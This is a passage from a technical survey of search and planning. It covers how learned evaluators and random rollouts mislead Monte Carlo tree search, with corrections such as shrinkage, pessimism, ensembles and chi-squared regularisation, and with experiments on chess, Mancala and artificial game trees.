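Averaging reduces only errors that differ between leaves. If the leaves below each of the ten moves share one error of standard deviation 1, the inflation goes back to 1.54, even with a million leaves per move. Coulom also found that averaging gave underestimates, because it counts moves that no sensible player would choose.

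MCTS starts by roughly averaging its children's values and moves towards taking the maximum, because the children with the best results get most of the visits. In a program that uses rollouts, a child has had many fresh results by the time it dominates the average. In a program that uses a network, the visits may be concentrating on positions whose value the network overestimates.

An opponent changes the calculation because the program takes the minimum over the opponent's replies. With ten moves, ten replies to each and the same independent errors, the value at the root is about −0.7, an underestimate. One overrated position isn't enough to make a move look good, because the simulated opponent will choose a different reply, so the network has to overrate the positions after every reply. Independent errors rarely produce this, but an error that affects a whole type of position easily can.

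### Shrinkage, pessimism and ensembles

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate. If true values have mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and a plan's error has variance $e^2$, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times \text{score}$$

This adjustment removes the average disappointment if the assumed distributions are right. When all the scores are equally reliable, it shrinks them in the same proportion, so the planner's choice stays the same. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, suppose $s=1$, a familiar plan scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and a strange plan scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2. The adjusted scores are 1.6 and 0.6, so the planner chooses the familiar plan.

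Pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, has a similar result. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the familiar plan scores 1.5 and the strange one scores 1. Uncertainty-aware tree search applies such penalties inside the tree.

Both methods need to know which scores are unreliable. One way to estimate this is to train an ensemble of several evaluators and see where they disagree. Averaging them also reduces the error. If each of $K$ evaluators has an error variance of 1 and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

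$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five evaluators reduce the inflation among 10,000 equal plans from 3.86 to about 3.0, and adding more cannot reduce it below about 2.7. The error that more evaluators can't remove is the part they share, so they don't disagree about it. For example, ten driving-time models trained before the bridge closed would all confidently recommend the bridge.

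Better statistics for each decision may not improve a whole search. In a study with preregistered hypotheses, Hu and Tang tested a calibrated Bayesian rule and a rule that chose a new instruction on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over complete runs, neither beat simply keeping whichever instruction scored better.

Regularisation keeps the planner close to plans that a base model would produce, which are the ones on which developers usually train the evaluator. The form of the penalty matters. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the weight of a plan grows exponentially with its score, so a lead of 18.4 was enough for the one-in-a-billion fooling plan in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which gives each plan $y$ a probability of

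$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, $\hat r$ is the learned score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight now grows only in a straight line. To overtake the good plans in that example, the fooling plan would have to exceed the cutoff $\lambda$ by $10^8$ times as much as they do.

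For a fixed $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that performance stays above a floor no matter how large $N$ becomes. With the best $\beta$, the shortfall is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which they show is the best any method can guarantee with the same information. Choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers often don't know.

### Evaluators that guide every step

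So far the planner has scored each plan once. A process reward model scores an answer repeatedly as the language model writes it, so small errors can build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with an evaluator that estimates the average final reward if the base model finishes the answer from its current point. Rollouts from the base model would measure the same quantity, and developers often train such evaluators on rollout results.

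One of their examples uses strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string succeeds if it has no c. The sampler should produce all successful strings equally often. Suppose the evaluator is correct except that it overrates any partial string ending in a by 10%. A sampler that follows it step by step will choose the letter a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, that gives about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. All the strings still succeed, but their distribution barely overlaps with the correct one.

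In a second example, the reward is the fraction of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the target distribution has about 73% 1s. The evaluator is one step late, giving the correct value for the string without its latest digit. Both possible next digits therefore get the same score, and the sampler chooses between them at random. The score does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, which would help a sampler that could go back.

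Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, walks around the tree of partial answers and can backtrack. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise, it moves to a child or back to the parent, with probability proportional to a weight. The weight for a child is the base model's probability of that child times the child's estimated value, and the weight for the parent is the current node's estimated value. In the long run, VGB visits each node in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A finished answer has only one branch, whose weight is the base model's probability of that answer times its final reward. If that reward is exact, errors in the estimated values of unfinished answers don't affect the proportions of finished answers, which are therefore correct.

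The evaluator's errors then affect the running time instead of the result. If every estimate is within a factor of $k$ of the true value, the number of steps grows as $k^4$ and as the square of the answer's length. Compared with exact estimates, a factor of 2 requires up to 16 times as many steps, and a factor of 10 up to 10,000 times as many. If the final reward is also a learned estimate, the algorithm still keeps errors from building up but can't converge on the right distribution.

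The condition on $k$ requires the evaluator to give a hopeless partial answer a score of exactly zero, so it excludes the case that worries Turner, in which a worthless plan gets a high score. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that limits the errors on average over the target distribution. They show that a limit on additive error, such as every estimate being within 0.01 of the truth, isn't enough for any efficient algorithm.

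A sampler could avoid the evaluator by generating complete answers from the base model and keeping those that succeed. This is exact but can take far too long. In the three-letter example, a random string of 50 letters succeeds about once in 640 million attempts.

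## Theory of rollouts: what random play measures and when it suffices

Running more rollouts reduces sampling noise but not rollout bias. The bias at a position $s$ is $V^\pi(s)-V^*(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected result if the rollout policy $\pi$ chooses every later move, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected result under best play.

### A tree that random play gets wrong

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives an example with one player and two decisions. The player can go left and receive 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and 2. The best strategy is to go right and take the 2. Random rollouts that start by going right end at −3 or 2 with equal probability, so they average −0.5. A planner that compares only rollout averages therefore goes left and gets 1.

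MCTS corrects this by growing its tree. Once the tree contains both endings beyond "right", the selection formula sends most visits to the better one. If a share $p$ of the visits to "right" still ends at −3, the average for "right" is $2-5p$, which exceeds 1 when $p$ is below 0.2. Frankston and Howard tried a recursive variant of AlphaZero's search on this tree, without a trained network. After 1,003 simulations, the search estimated the value of "right" at 1.98 and chose it with probability 98.4%.

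Now suppose an opponent makes the second choice and left is worth −1. The opponent will pick −3, so the player should go left. The rollout average for right is still −0.5, which is higher than −1, so the planner goes right. It overrates that move by 2.5 points, although no part of the program is learned.

Extra rollouts make the planner more likely to make this mistake. With a single rollout from each move, the rollout for right returns −3 half the time, and the planner correctly goes left. With 100 rollouts it goes right about 98% of the time, and with 1,000 it practically always does. Putting the opponent's replies into the tree helps. If a share $q$ of the visits beyond "right" goes to the reply worth −3, the average for right is $2-5q$, which falls below −1 once $q$ exceeds 0.6.

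### When rollout bias can flatter a bad move

The bias has a different sign in the two trees. In a problem with one decision maker, random play can't do better on average than optimal play, so $V^\pi(s) \le V^*(s)$. Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, apply this bound to averaging backups. In such problems, the expected average below a bad move is at most the move's true value, however poor the later choices are.

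Maximising backups lack this protection, because overrating any one of the actions that could follow a bad move can make that move look good. If each move has 3 possible outcomes and each outcome allows 10 actions, there are 30 estimates that must not be too high one step down and 900 two steps down.

For a lone planner with an exact simulator and the right final reward, rollout bias never makes a plan look better than it is. Sampling noise still can, through the optimiser's curse, but fresh rollouts correct that. However, the planner misses good plans that need precise follow-up. If a plan gives a reward of 1 only after ten correct choices between two options, its expected reward under random play is 1/1,024, and a plan that always gives 0.1 looks about a hundred times better.

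The protection disappears when there is an opponent, because random play can make the opponent's moves too weak as well as the player's. Suppose a move loses to one of 30 replies and wins against the other 29. Chess players call such a move a trap. Random rollouts give it a 97% success rate, well above a sound move that wins 60% of random games. If one move in 100 is a trap, a planner that compares 5 moves encounters one about 5% of the time, and a planner that compares 500 almost always does. Rollout bias is then a fixed error that the planner selects for, as it would with the errors of a value network.

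### Improving on the rollout policy

Rollouts do come with a guarantee, though a modest one. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected result of playing $a$ in position $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that always plays the action with the highest $Q^\pi$. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ from every position:

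$$V^{\pi'}(s)\;\ge\;\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;V^\pi(s)$$

The second inequality holds because the best action is at least as good as whatever $\pi$ would have played. The first follows by working backwards from the last decision, where the two sides are equal. At any earlier decision, $\pi'$ plays the best-looking action and then continues with $\pi'$ instead of $\pi$, which by the previous step can't lower the value.

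In the one-player tree, random play earns 0.25 on average, the improved policy earns 1, and best play earns 2. A second round, with rollouts that follow the improved policy, reaches 2. That policy would take the 2 if it ever went right, so the rollouts value going right at 2 and the planner chooses it. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) notes that enough rounds of this kind reach an optimal policy in any finite problem. However, each added round multiplies the computation. If a first-round decision takes 1,000 rollouts of 50 moves each, or 50,000 simulated moves, a second-round decision needs up to 50,000 simulated moves for each of its own 50,000, or 2.5 billion in total.

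The guarantee assumes exact averages and a correct simulator. *AlphaRank* (2024) points out that with estimated averages, improvement at a given step is certain only if the estimates rank the options correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the rollouts come from a consistent rule. If a heuristic changes its plan when restarted halfway, planning with it can give a worse result than the heuristic alone, according to *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020).

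Finally, any opponent must play the way the rollouts assume. In the two-player tree, going right earns −0.5 against a random opponent, an improvement on the −0.75 earned by choosing at random between left and right. Against an opponent that plays well, going right earns −3, which is worse than the −2 earned by choosing at random.

The theorem also doesn't bound the size of the improvement. Tesauro and Galperin, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, posted online in 2025), measured it in backgammon, using a random player or one of three small neural networks to choose the moves inside rollouts. Every rollout ran to the end of the game. They graded each player's moves on about 800 positions using rollouts by TD-Gammon, a stronger program.

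| Rule that draws the moves | Points lost per move, playing directly | Points lost per move, choosing by rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Weakest network | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Middle network | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Strongest network | 0.029 | 0.007 |

Random rollouts cut the random player's losses by 60%, but it still lost almost twice as much per move as the weakest network did without rollouts. All the rollouts ended in true results, so the large differences in the last column come mainly from differences between the players.

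### Convergence of a growing tree

Tree search can go further than one round of improvement because it gradually replaces random moves with moves it has tested. The convergence proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári works upwards from the last decision. Each move there has a fixed distribution of results, so choosing among them is a standard multi-armed bandit problem. The search gives nearly all its visits to the best move, and the average result at that node approaches that move's value. One level up, the distribution of results shifts at first because the search below is still changing how often it picks each move. Once the results stabilize, the same argument applies. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a fixed number of steps and a simulator that draws from the true distribution.

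*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) identifies a gap in this proof. The proof relies on an independence condition that fails inside a tree, where each result depends on how earlier results have changed the search. Large deviations from the average are therefore more common than the proof allows. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the same gap.

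The repaired version replaces the exploration term $\sqrt{\ln N/N_j}$ with one proportional to $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{N_j}$. For a move with 100 of its parent's 10,000 visits, and leaving constants aside, this raises the term from 0.30 to 1, so the search tries neglected moves more often. For a tree of fixed depth $H$, Shah and colleagues prove that after $n$ simulations the expected estimate at the root differs from the true value by at most

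$$\gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{\eta-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the values at the bottom of the tree, and $\eta$ is a constant between ½ and 1. More simulations shrink only the second term. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the tree is 10 moves deep and the values at the bottom are wrong by up to 0.4, the first term is 0.36 after a thousand simulations and still 0.36 after a billion.

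The error $\varepsilon_0$ is relative to best play, so it includes rollout bias just as it includes a network's mistakes. The error disappears when the tree is deep enough to contain the game's endings.

Shah and colleagues covered only problems without chance events. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to chance events with fixed probabilities. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) adds a guarantee for searches that merge identical positions.

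Kocsis and Szepesvári also compared their tree search with plain Monte Carlo planning, which draws all its moves uniformly. On random two-player game trees, the failure rate of plain Monte Carlo levelled off well above zero, while the tree search kept improving until it chose the correct move every time. The number of simulations this took grew roughly as the square root of the number of endings in the game tree.

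### A chain that defeats the search

Convergence can be extremely slow. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) construct a chain of $D$ decisions between stopping and continuing. Stopping at step $d$ gives a reward of $1-d/D$, and continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. In a chain of ten steps, the rewards for stopping are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, so continuing looks worse with each step until the last.

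Until the search has found the final 1, every result from continuing is at least $1/D$ below the payment for stopping now. The exploration term has to make up this difference. Let $m_d$ be the number of visits to the position after $d$ continuations. With a logarithmic term, the search can't continue all the way down unless

$$m_{d-1}\;\ge\;e^{m_d/(2D^2)}$$

at every step. Each position also needs at least twice as many visits as the one after it. In a chain of 20 steps, the position at depth 6 therefore needs at least 8,192 visits. The inequality then requires about 28,000 at depth 5 and about $10^{15}$ at depth 4. An exhaustive search of a full tree with 20 two-way choices would look at about a million endings.

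*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the result to AlphaZero's selection formula. Changing the exploration term from logarithmic to polynomial reduces the number of simulations needed, but that number can still far exceed the number of endings in a full tree. With the polynomial term that Coquelin and Munos tried, a chain of 32 steps takes at least $2^{1024}$ simulations, while a full tree of that depth has $2^{32}$ endings. With AlphaZero's formula, an exploration constant of 2 and a policy network that gives every move equal probability, a chain of 16 steps takes at least $2^{128}$ simulations, compared with 65,536 endings.

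All the rewards in the chain are exact, so a learned evaluator does not cause this delay. The search averages true results, and those averages keep leading it away from the best plan. Stopping immediately loses only $1/D$ of the reward here, but if every reward for stopping were halved, the same argument would hold and the loss would be more than half.

The result depends on the search revisiting endings it has already reached. Orseau and Munos note that a program could avoid these repeat visits in a problem without chance events, and the bounds would then not apply. Coquelin and Munos propose a larger exploration term near the root, which gives a much better worst case. However, the search then samples both actions almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, even when one branch is obviously better.

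*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that worst-case bounds like these don't explain why the same algorithm plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. The explanation must be some property that Go has and the chain lacks.

### Smooth problems

One candidate is smoothness, meaning that similar positions have similar values. *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (James, Konidaris and Rosman, 2017) starts from the fact that a planner only needs to rank its moves correctly. In its simplest example, an agent walks along a line from position 0 to a goal at position $N$, with a reward of $-1$ per step. With $N=10$, the value of the start is $-10$ under the best policy and $-110$ under a random walk. The random-walk values are far too low, but they rise with every step towards the goal, so a planner that follows them walks straight there.

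James and colleagues give a sufficient condition for problems with one decision maker and rewards only at the end. Suppose the true values of two states at distance $d$ never differ by more than $Md$. Let $d_{\max}$ be the largest distance between any two states, $n$ the number of endings within reach, and $\varepsilon$ the true advantage of move $a$ over move $b$. Random play then puts $a$ above $b$ if

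$$M < \frac{n\,\varepsilon}{(n-1)\,d_{\max}}$$

The argument is that random play can underrate $a$ by at most $\frac{n-1}{n}Md_{\max}$, and it can't overrate $b$, because the agent has no opponent.

Smoothness limits $\varepsilon$ to at most $Md_{\max}$, so with 100 endings the condition requires the two moves to differ by more than 99% of the largest difference that smoothness allows. Few real decisions would meet this condition, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

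James and colleagues measured how often a one-step lookahead on random-play values chose an optimal action on a 10-by-10 grid. It did so less often as they made the transitions less smooth. They also used tree search to look for the highest point of a curve. The curve's maximum of 1 lay in its jagged half, and the smoother half reached only 0.85. The search spent most of its time in the smoother half and moved to the jagged half too late to explore it well. The points it chose averaged 0.67 in height, lower than if it had stayed in the smoother half.

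Replacing uniform rollouts with informed ones can help or hurt. In trees with five moves per position, rollouts that played the best move 60% of the time beat uniform ones at every budget tested. With 30 simulations per move, rollouts that strongly favoured a wrong move led the search to worse choices than uniform rollouts did. A confident policy is risky because it rarely produces the results that would correct it.

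### How often random play ranks moves correctly

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether always choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. They used 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some of the games so that they could list every state and compute exact values. The strategy was optimal in 104 environments (67%).

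The share was higher in environments where PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy. Acting on random-play values was optimal in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO succeeded and in 24 of the 60 where it failed.

Even when the exact values of random play rank actions correctly, estimating those values well enough to recover the ranking may take a very large number of rollouts. Consider a task with 31 choices between two actions, where only one sequence earns any reward. Random play ranks the first move correctly, because the wrong move never leads to reward. But after the right move, a rollout succeeds only if all 30 remaining random choices are correct, so the planner needs about a billion rollouts to detect the difference.

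Laidlaw and colleagues combine ordering and cost in one number, the effective horizon. Their planner tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions and runs $m$ random rollouts after each. If there are $A$ actions to choose from, this takes $A^k m$ rollouts per decision. The effective horizon is

$$H=\min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of rollouts per sequence that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With four actions, two steps of exhaustive lookahead and 64 rollouts per sequence, a decision takes $16\times 64 = 4^5$ rollouts, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 5.

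The task in which only one action sequence is rewarded has an effective horizon close to its full length. If each correct action before the first mistake earns a point, the effective horizon is short, and it stays short even if the player receives all the points at the end. A delayed reward is therefore not an obstacle in itself, as long as a good early move visibly raises the average result of random play. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This corresponds to at most about 74,000 rollouts per decision, compared with $7\times 10^{23}$ possible action sequences.

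These figures make random rollouts look better than they would in a typical game against an opponent. All 155 environments are deterministic and have one decision maker, and James and colleagues also left out opponents. Neither set of results applies to the two-player tree, where random play overrates a losing move.

### Conditions under which terminal outcomes suffice

Taken together, the guarantees and counterexamples give five conditions for a planner that evaluates unfinished positions only by rollouts.

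| Condition | Error if it fails | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| The final reward is the real objective | Results that score well but fail the task | Finds more of them |
| The simulator is accurate | Plans that work only in simulation | Settles on the best simulated plan |
| Rollouts reach the end | A heuristic or learned score replaces the outcome | Helps if the score is more accurate at deeper positions |
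| Random play ranks the moves correctly | A worse move has the higher average | More rollouts confirm the error; a deeper tree can correct it |
| There are enough visits for the depth | Luck, or a reply the search has hardly tried | Corrects the error, sometimes far too slowly |

The first two conditions have to hold before any search starts, because the theorems concern only the reward and simulator the program has. Even a 1% chance of error at each simulated step leaves about 40% of 50-step rollouts with at least one error. Cömer and colleagues assume that the probabilities of chance events stay fixed, so their guarantee doesn't cover environments where those probabilities change.

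Breaking the third condition can make a program stronger. Tesauro and Galperin also cut rollouts short after 7 or 11 steps and used a larger network to score the positions reached. The thorough version of this method lost between 0.002 and 0.003 points per move, less than half as much as the best player that rolled every game out to the end. The larger networks chose better moves but were too slow for complete rollouts, and stopping early also reduced the noise. The smaller figure may understate the loss, because the same network had produced the grades.

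*Most Likely Sequence Generation* likewise notes that shortened rollouts can do worse than the policy they start from, but that the known examples are artificial and such cases are apparently rare in practice. So a program that stops its rollouts early may well play better on average. But stopping early also brings back a learned score, whose errors the search can select for.

The last two conditions can partly make up for each other. If random play already ranks the moves at the root correctly, the planner needs no tree, only enough rollouts to tell the moves apart. When two moves each win about half of their random games and their win rates differ by one percentage point, this takes about 20,000 rollouts per move. If random play ranks moves correctly only from two moves further on, the tree has to cover those two moves first. With 20 legal moves at each step, the planner then needs rollouts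 from each of 400 positions. In the worst case, the ranking is wrong until the last few moves, and the search has to build most of the tree before the right move has the highest average.

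## Experiments on artificial game trees and chess

It is easy to see that random play overrates the losing move in a tree with three endings, but measuring how often this happens in a real game requires knowing the true values of its positions. Chess is convenient because ordinary chess programs can prove short forced wins and judge most other positions well. Designers of artificial games can go further and fix the true value of every position in advance.

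### Search traps in chess

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) say that a move leads into a level-$k$ search trap if the opponent can then force a win within $k$ plies, where a ply is one move by one side. A level-1 trap allows immediate checkmate. In a level-3 trap, the opponent has a move after which every reply allows checkmate.

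Researchers looked for shallow traps in 200 grandmaster games and in 200 games by a program that moved at random a third of the time. After 47 plies, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the program's positions had at least one legal move into a shallow trap. If a tenth of positions contain one, a player meets about four in a 40-move game. Go games rarely end abruptly after one bad move, because the result depends on territory across the whole board.

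They tested UCT, which is tree search with Kocsis and Szepesvári's selection rule, and used random playouts. They compared it with minimax search, which examines every move by both sides to a fixed depth and assumes that each side picks its best one. They let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to prove the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the correct value of every trap move in this table is −1.

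| Trap | UCT's favourite move | Minimax's favourite move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

Each row comes from a single position, so the table doesn't show how often UCT plays into a trap. UCT would have avoided the trap in these four positions, but at level 5 it rated a move into a forced loss only 0.01 below its top-rated move. Ramanujan and colleagues expected it to do worse with less extreme mistakes, such as losing a piece.

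In another test, UCT started inside the trap, so every simulation had to deal with it. UCT could also examine ten times as many positions as minimax. It quickly solved the level-3 trap. At levels 5 and 7, its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, although some level-7 runs found the win. In the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven plies deep, beyond the point where the opponent could have won.

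### Better evaluations

Random playouts evaluate chess positions poorly, but this explains only part of UCT's weakness at the game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, by the same three researchers, replaced the playouts with the hand-written evaluation from GNU Chess. With 50 simulations per move, the new version scored 55% against the old one with 10,000, and with 1,000 simulations it scored 96.5%. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluation.

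When neither search used any knowledge of chess, UCT scored 74%, 94% and 96% against minimax searches of two, four and six plies, which evaluated each unfinished position at the edge of their trees with one random playout. Minimax took maxima and minima of these single random results, and the optimiser's curse is most severe in that situation. Averaging makes a search less sensitive to noisy values, but it also makes a refutation harder to detect.

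The same researchers tried playouts in which both sides chose their moves by a two-ply minimax search. In a typical grandmaster position, these playouts ranked the moves much as an eight-ply search did. Random playouts and the GNU Chess evaluation on its own both agreed with the eight-ply search far less. Better playouts had plenty to correct, since the two-ply and eight-ply searches disagreed sharply about the value of the best move at least once in 26 of 50 grandmaster games.

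Playouts with better moves can give worse evaluations. Baier and Winands, in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, tested playouts in Connect Four that looked one ply ahead for a win. With equal numbers of simulations, the program using them won only 36.3% of its games against one with uniformly random playouts.

To explain how this could happen, they describe a position that a player can win with one of four moves. After each of the other three, the opponent has three replies, one of which wins for the opponent. A uniform playout returns the correct result, a win, with probability

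$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\times\tfrac23 = 0.75$$

If the opponent can spot an immediate win during the playout, the probability falls to 0.25. The playout now underrates a winning position because only the opponent's mistakes have been corrected.

### Taking the search apart in Mancala

Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, compared the parts of UCT and minimax using Mancala, a game of sowing and capturing stones that both methods play well. UCT was too weak at chess, and minimax too weak at Go, for a fair comparison in either game. The researchers varied which positions UCT added to its tree, how it evaluated them and how it combined the values.

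The exploration constant $c$ controls the shape of the tree. At $c=0$ the search followed a few lines very deep and missed too many moves. At $c=20$ it searched nearly everything to a similar depth, much as minimax would. It played best at $c=2.5$, with a tree that was dense near the root and sparse further down.

When the total number of playouts was fixed, the program played best with one playout from each new position. Running more from the same position improved play only slightly before the gains levelled off, while adding positions helped a great deal. This is expected from rollout bias, because a larger tree starts its playouts nearer the end of the game, where random play gives a better estimate of a position's value.

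Even so, a very simple evaluation, the difference between the two sides' captured stones, did much better than playouts. It also changed the best way to combine values. With playouts, averaging was better than taking the best move's value until a position had many visits, as Coulom had found in Go. With the stone count, taking the best move's value was already as good as averaging at 500 simulations, and its advantage grew with more simulations.

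Finally, they tested where in the game UCT gained its advantage over minimax. UCT, now using the stone count and best-move values, played minimax until the number of finished games in minimax's tree exceeded 0.3% of the number of unfinished positions. Two copies of a 16-ply minimax program then completed the game. At every opponent search depth, UCT won more often this way than when it played to the end itself. It was stronger relative to minimax when the search reached few finished games than when it reached many. Having exact results within reach therefore gives UCT no advantage over minimax, which makes better use of them.

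### Traps in other games

Baier and Winands counted traps in four games and ran 1,000 random playouts from each trap move they found. Catch the Lion, a chess-like game on a 3-by-4 board, had the most traps and the most misleading playouts. Breakthrough, a race between pawns, came next, followed by Connect Four. Othello had almost no traps until the board was nearly full, and playouts from its traps were almost perfectly accurate.

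They then added short minimax searches inside the tree. These used no evaluation at all and could recognise only finished games. With one second per move, the best version of this program won the following shares of 5,000 games against the original:

| Game, from most traps to fewest | Wins with minimax added |
|---|---|
| Catch the Lion | 76.8% |
| Breakthrough | 67.3% |
| Connect Four | 53.6% |
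| Othello | 50.8% |

The Othello result is indistinguishable from an even score. In the other games, a search for forced losses used only the rules and found useful information that the playouts had missed. The original program already had some protection because it used MCTS-Solver, which marks a move as lost once the tree contains a proven winning reply, instead of averaging that reply with the rest.

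It is less clear how much protection MCTS-Solver gives. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that an efficient program using MCTS-Solver handles shallow traps even with random playouts. The paper also describes a failed attempt to construct a Breakthrough position in which traps would show the benefit of implicit minimax backups.

In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson built a difficult position for ordinary MCTS on a Breakthrough board with walls. White has a certain win in the middle, but can also make what they called an optimistic move, a pawn advance at the side that threatens to win but loses if Black makes the one correct reply. With six white and six black pawns in the middle, the program chose the optimistic move in all 1,000 runs after examining a million positions. After 50 million positions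 it no longer chose that move, but it chose a winning move in only 9 runs. In the other 991 it wasted its turn blocking a similar threat from Black.

When each side had one pawn in the middle, the program chose correctly in every run after half a million positions. Fewer pawns mean fewer legal replies, so simulations find the refutation more often. For comparison, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives 1,000 to 10,000 simulations as typical for an MCTS search.

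### Slow recovery from a misleading start

A search that discovers a refutation still has to outweigh all the good results it collected earlier. *Understanding Sampling Style* gives a formula for this. Suppose $n$ simulations through a position have averaged $v$, and the search now finds a line that always wins. To raise the average to $\tau$, it needs

$$n\,\frac{\tau-v}{1-\tau}$$

further wins. After 1,000 simulations with an average of 0, reaching 0.7 takes another 2,333 wins in a row.

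*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* also measured the delay in artificial games 20 plies deep, with two moves in each position. Going left at the root let the player force a win, and going right let the opponent force one. The remaining endings averaged 0.5 on the right and 0 on the left, so the losing move looked better under light sampling.

When both winning plans were short, the search settled on the win after 36 simulations if its first results happened to favour the left, and after 148 if they favoured the right. When the opponent's plan lay deep in the tree, it took 560 and 3,800 simulations respectively. More search corrected the error in these cases, but the number of simulations needed depended on how hard the refutation was to find.

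### Critical win–loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a family of artificial games in which more search can make decisions worse. Every position is a win for one side or the other. If the side to move is losing, all its moves lose. If it is winning, one randomly selected move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. Every move from a winning position keeps the win when $\gamma=0$, and only one does when $\gamma=1$. The program creates positions only when the search reaches them, so the games can be enormous.

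If each position has $b$ moves, the average share of a winning player's moves that keep the win is

$$k = 1-\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{b}$$

A correct move by the player at the root leads to a won position and an incorrect move leads to a lost one, so the two positions differ by 1 in the probability of winning. Play then continues at random. If a share $p$ of the positions it might reach are wins for the player, one more random move by the player changes that share to $kp$, and one by the opponent changes it to $1-k+kp$. Both kinds of move multiply the gap between the two branches by $k$, so after $j$ random plies the gap is $k^j$.

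The table shows the gaps that remain after 20 random plies when each position has two moves. The last column gives the number of playouts per move needed to make the gap twice its standard error.

| Critical rate | $k$ | Gap after 20 plies | Playouts needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.36 | about 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.003 | about 200,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | about 2 trillion |

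In this model, the exact averages of random play always rank the two moves correctly, but at high critical rates the difference between the averages is far too small to detect. Nguyen and Ramanujan considered two playout evaluators, one returning the result of a single random playout and the other returning the exact average. More than about 20 plies from the end, won and lost positions received practically identical evaluations, and the choice of move at the root was mostly random.

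They then proved that a perfect evaluator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the search learns the true value of each position as it adds it to the tree. After adding just the two positions below the root, it has one win and one loss and chooses correctly. If it then expands every branch equally, most of its tree will consist of deep positions, and the share of wins among them is nearly the same on both sides. Averaging their values with the first two obscures the difference that identified the correct move.

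Their theorem covers games with $\gamma=1$. A search of $N$ positions can decide worse as it grows if the exploration constant satisfies

$$c \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

For 10,000 positions, $c$ must be at least about 233,000, a value no sensible program would use; the standard value is $\sqrt2$. The theorem shows that averaging alone can cause the decline, but only experiments can show whether the decline happens at ordinary settings. The theorem does not contradict the convergence proofs, which hold $c$ fixed while the search grows.

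### More search, worse decisions

Researchers call this decline lookahead pathology and first found it in minimax search in the 1980s. To test UCT for it, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most 50 plies deep, and increased the search from 10 to 100,000 simulations. Their main evaluator imitated the chess program Stockfish. It scored each won position by drawing from the distribution of scores that Stockfish gives won chess positions without looking ahead, and it scored lost positions the same way from the distribution for lost ones.

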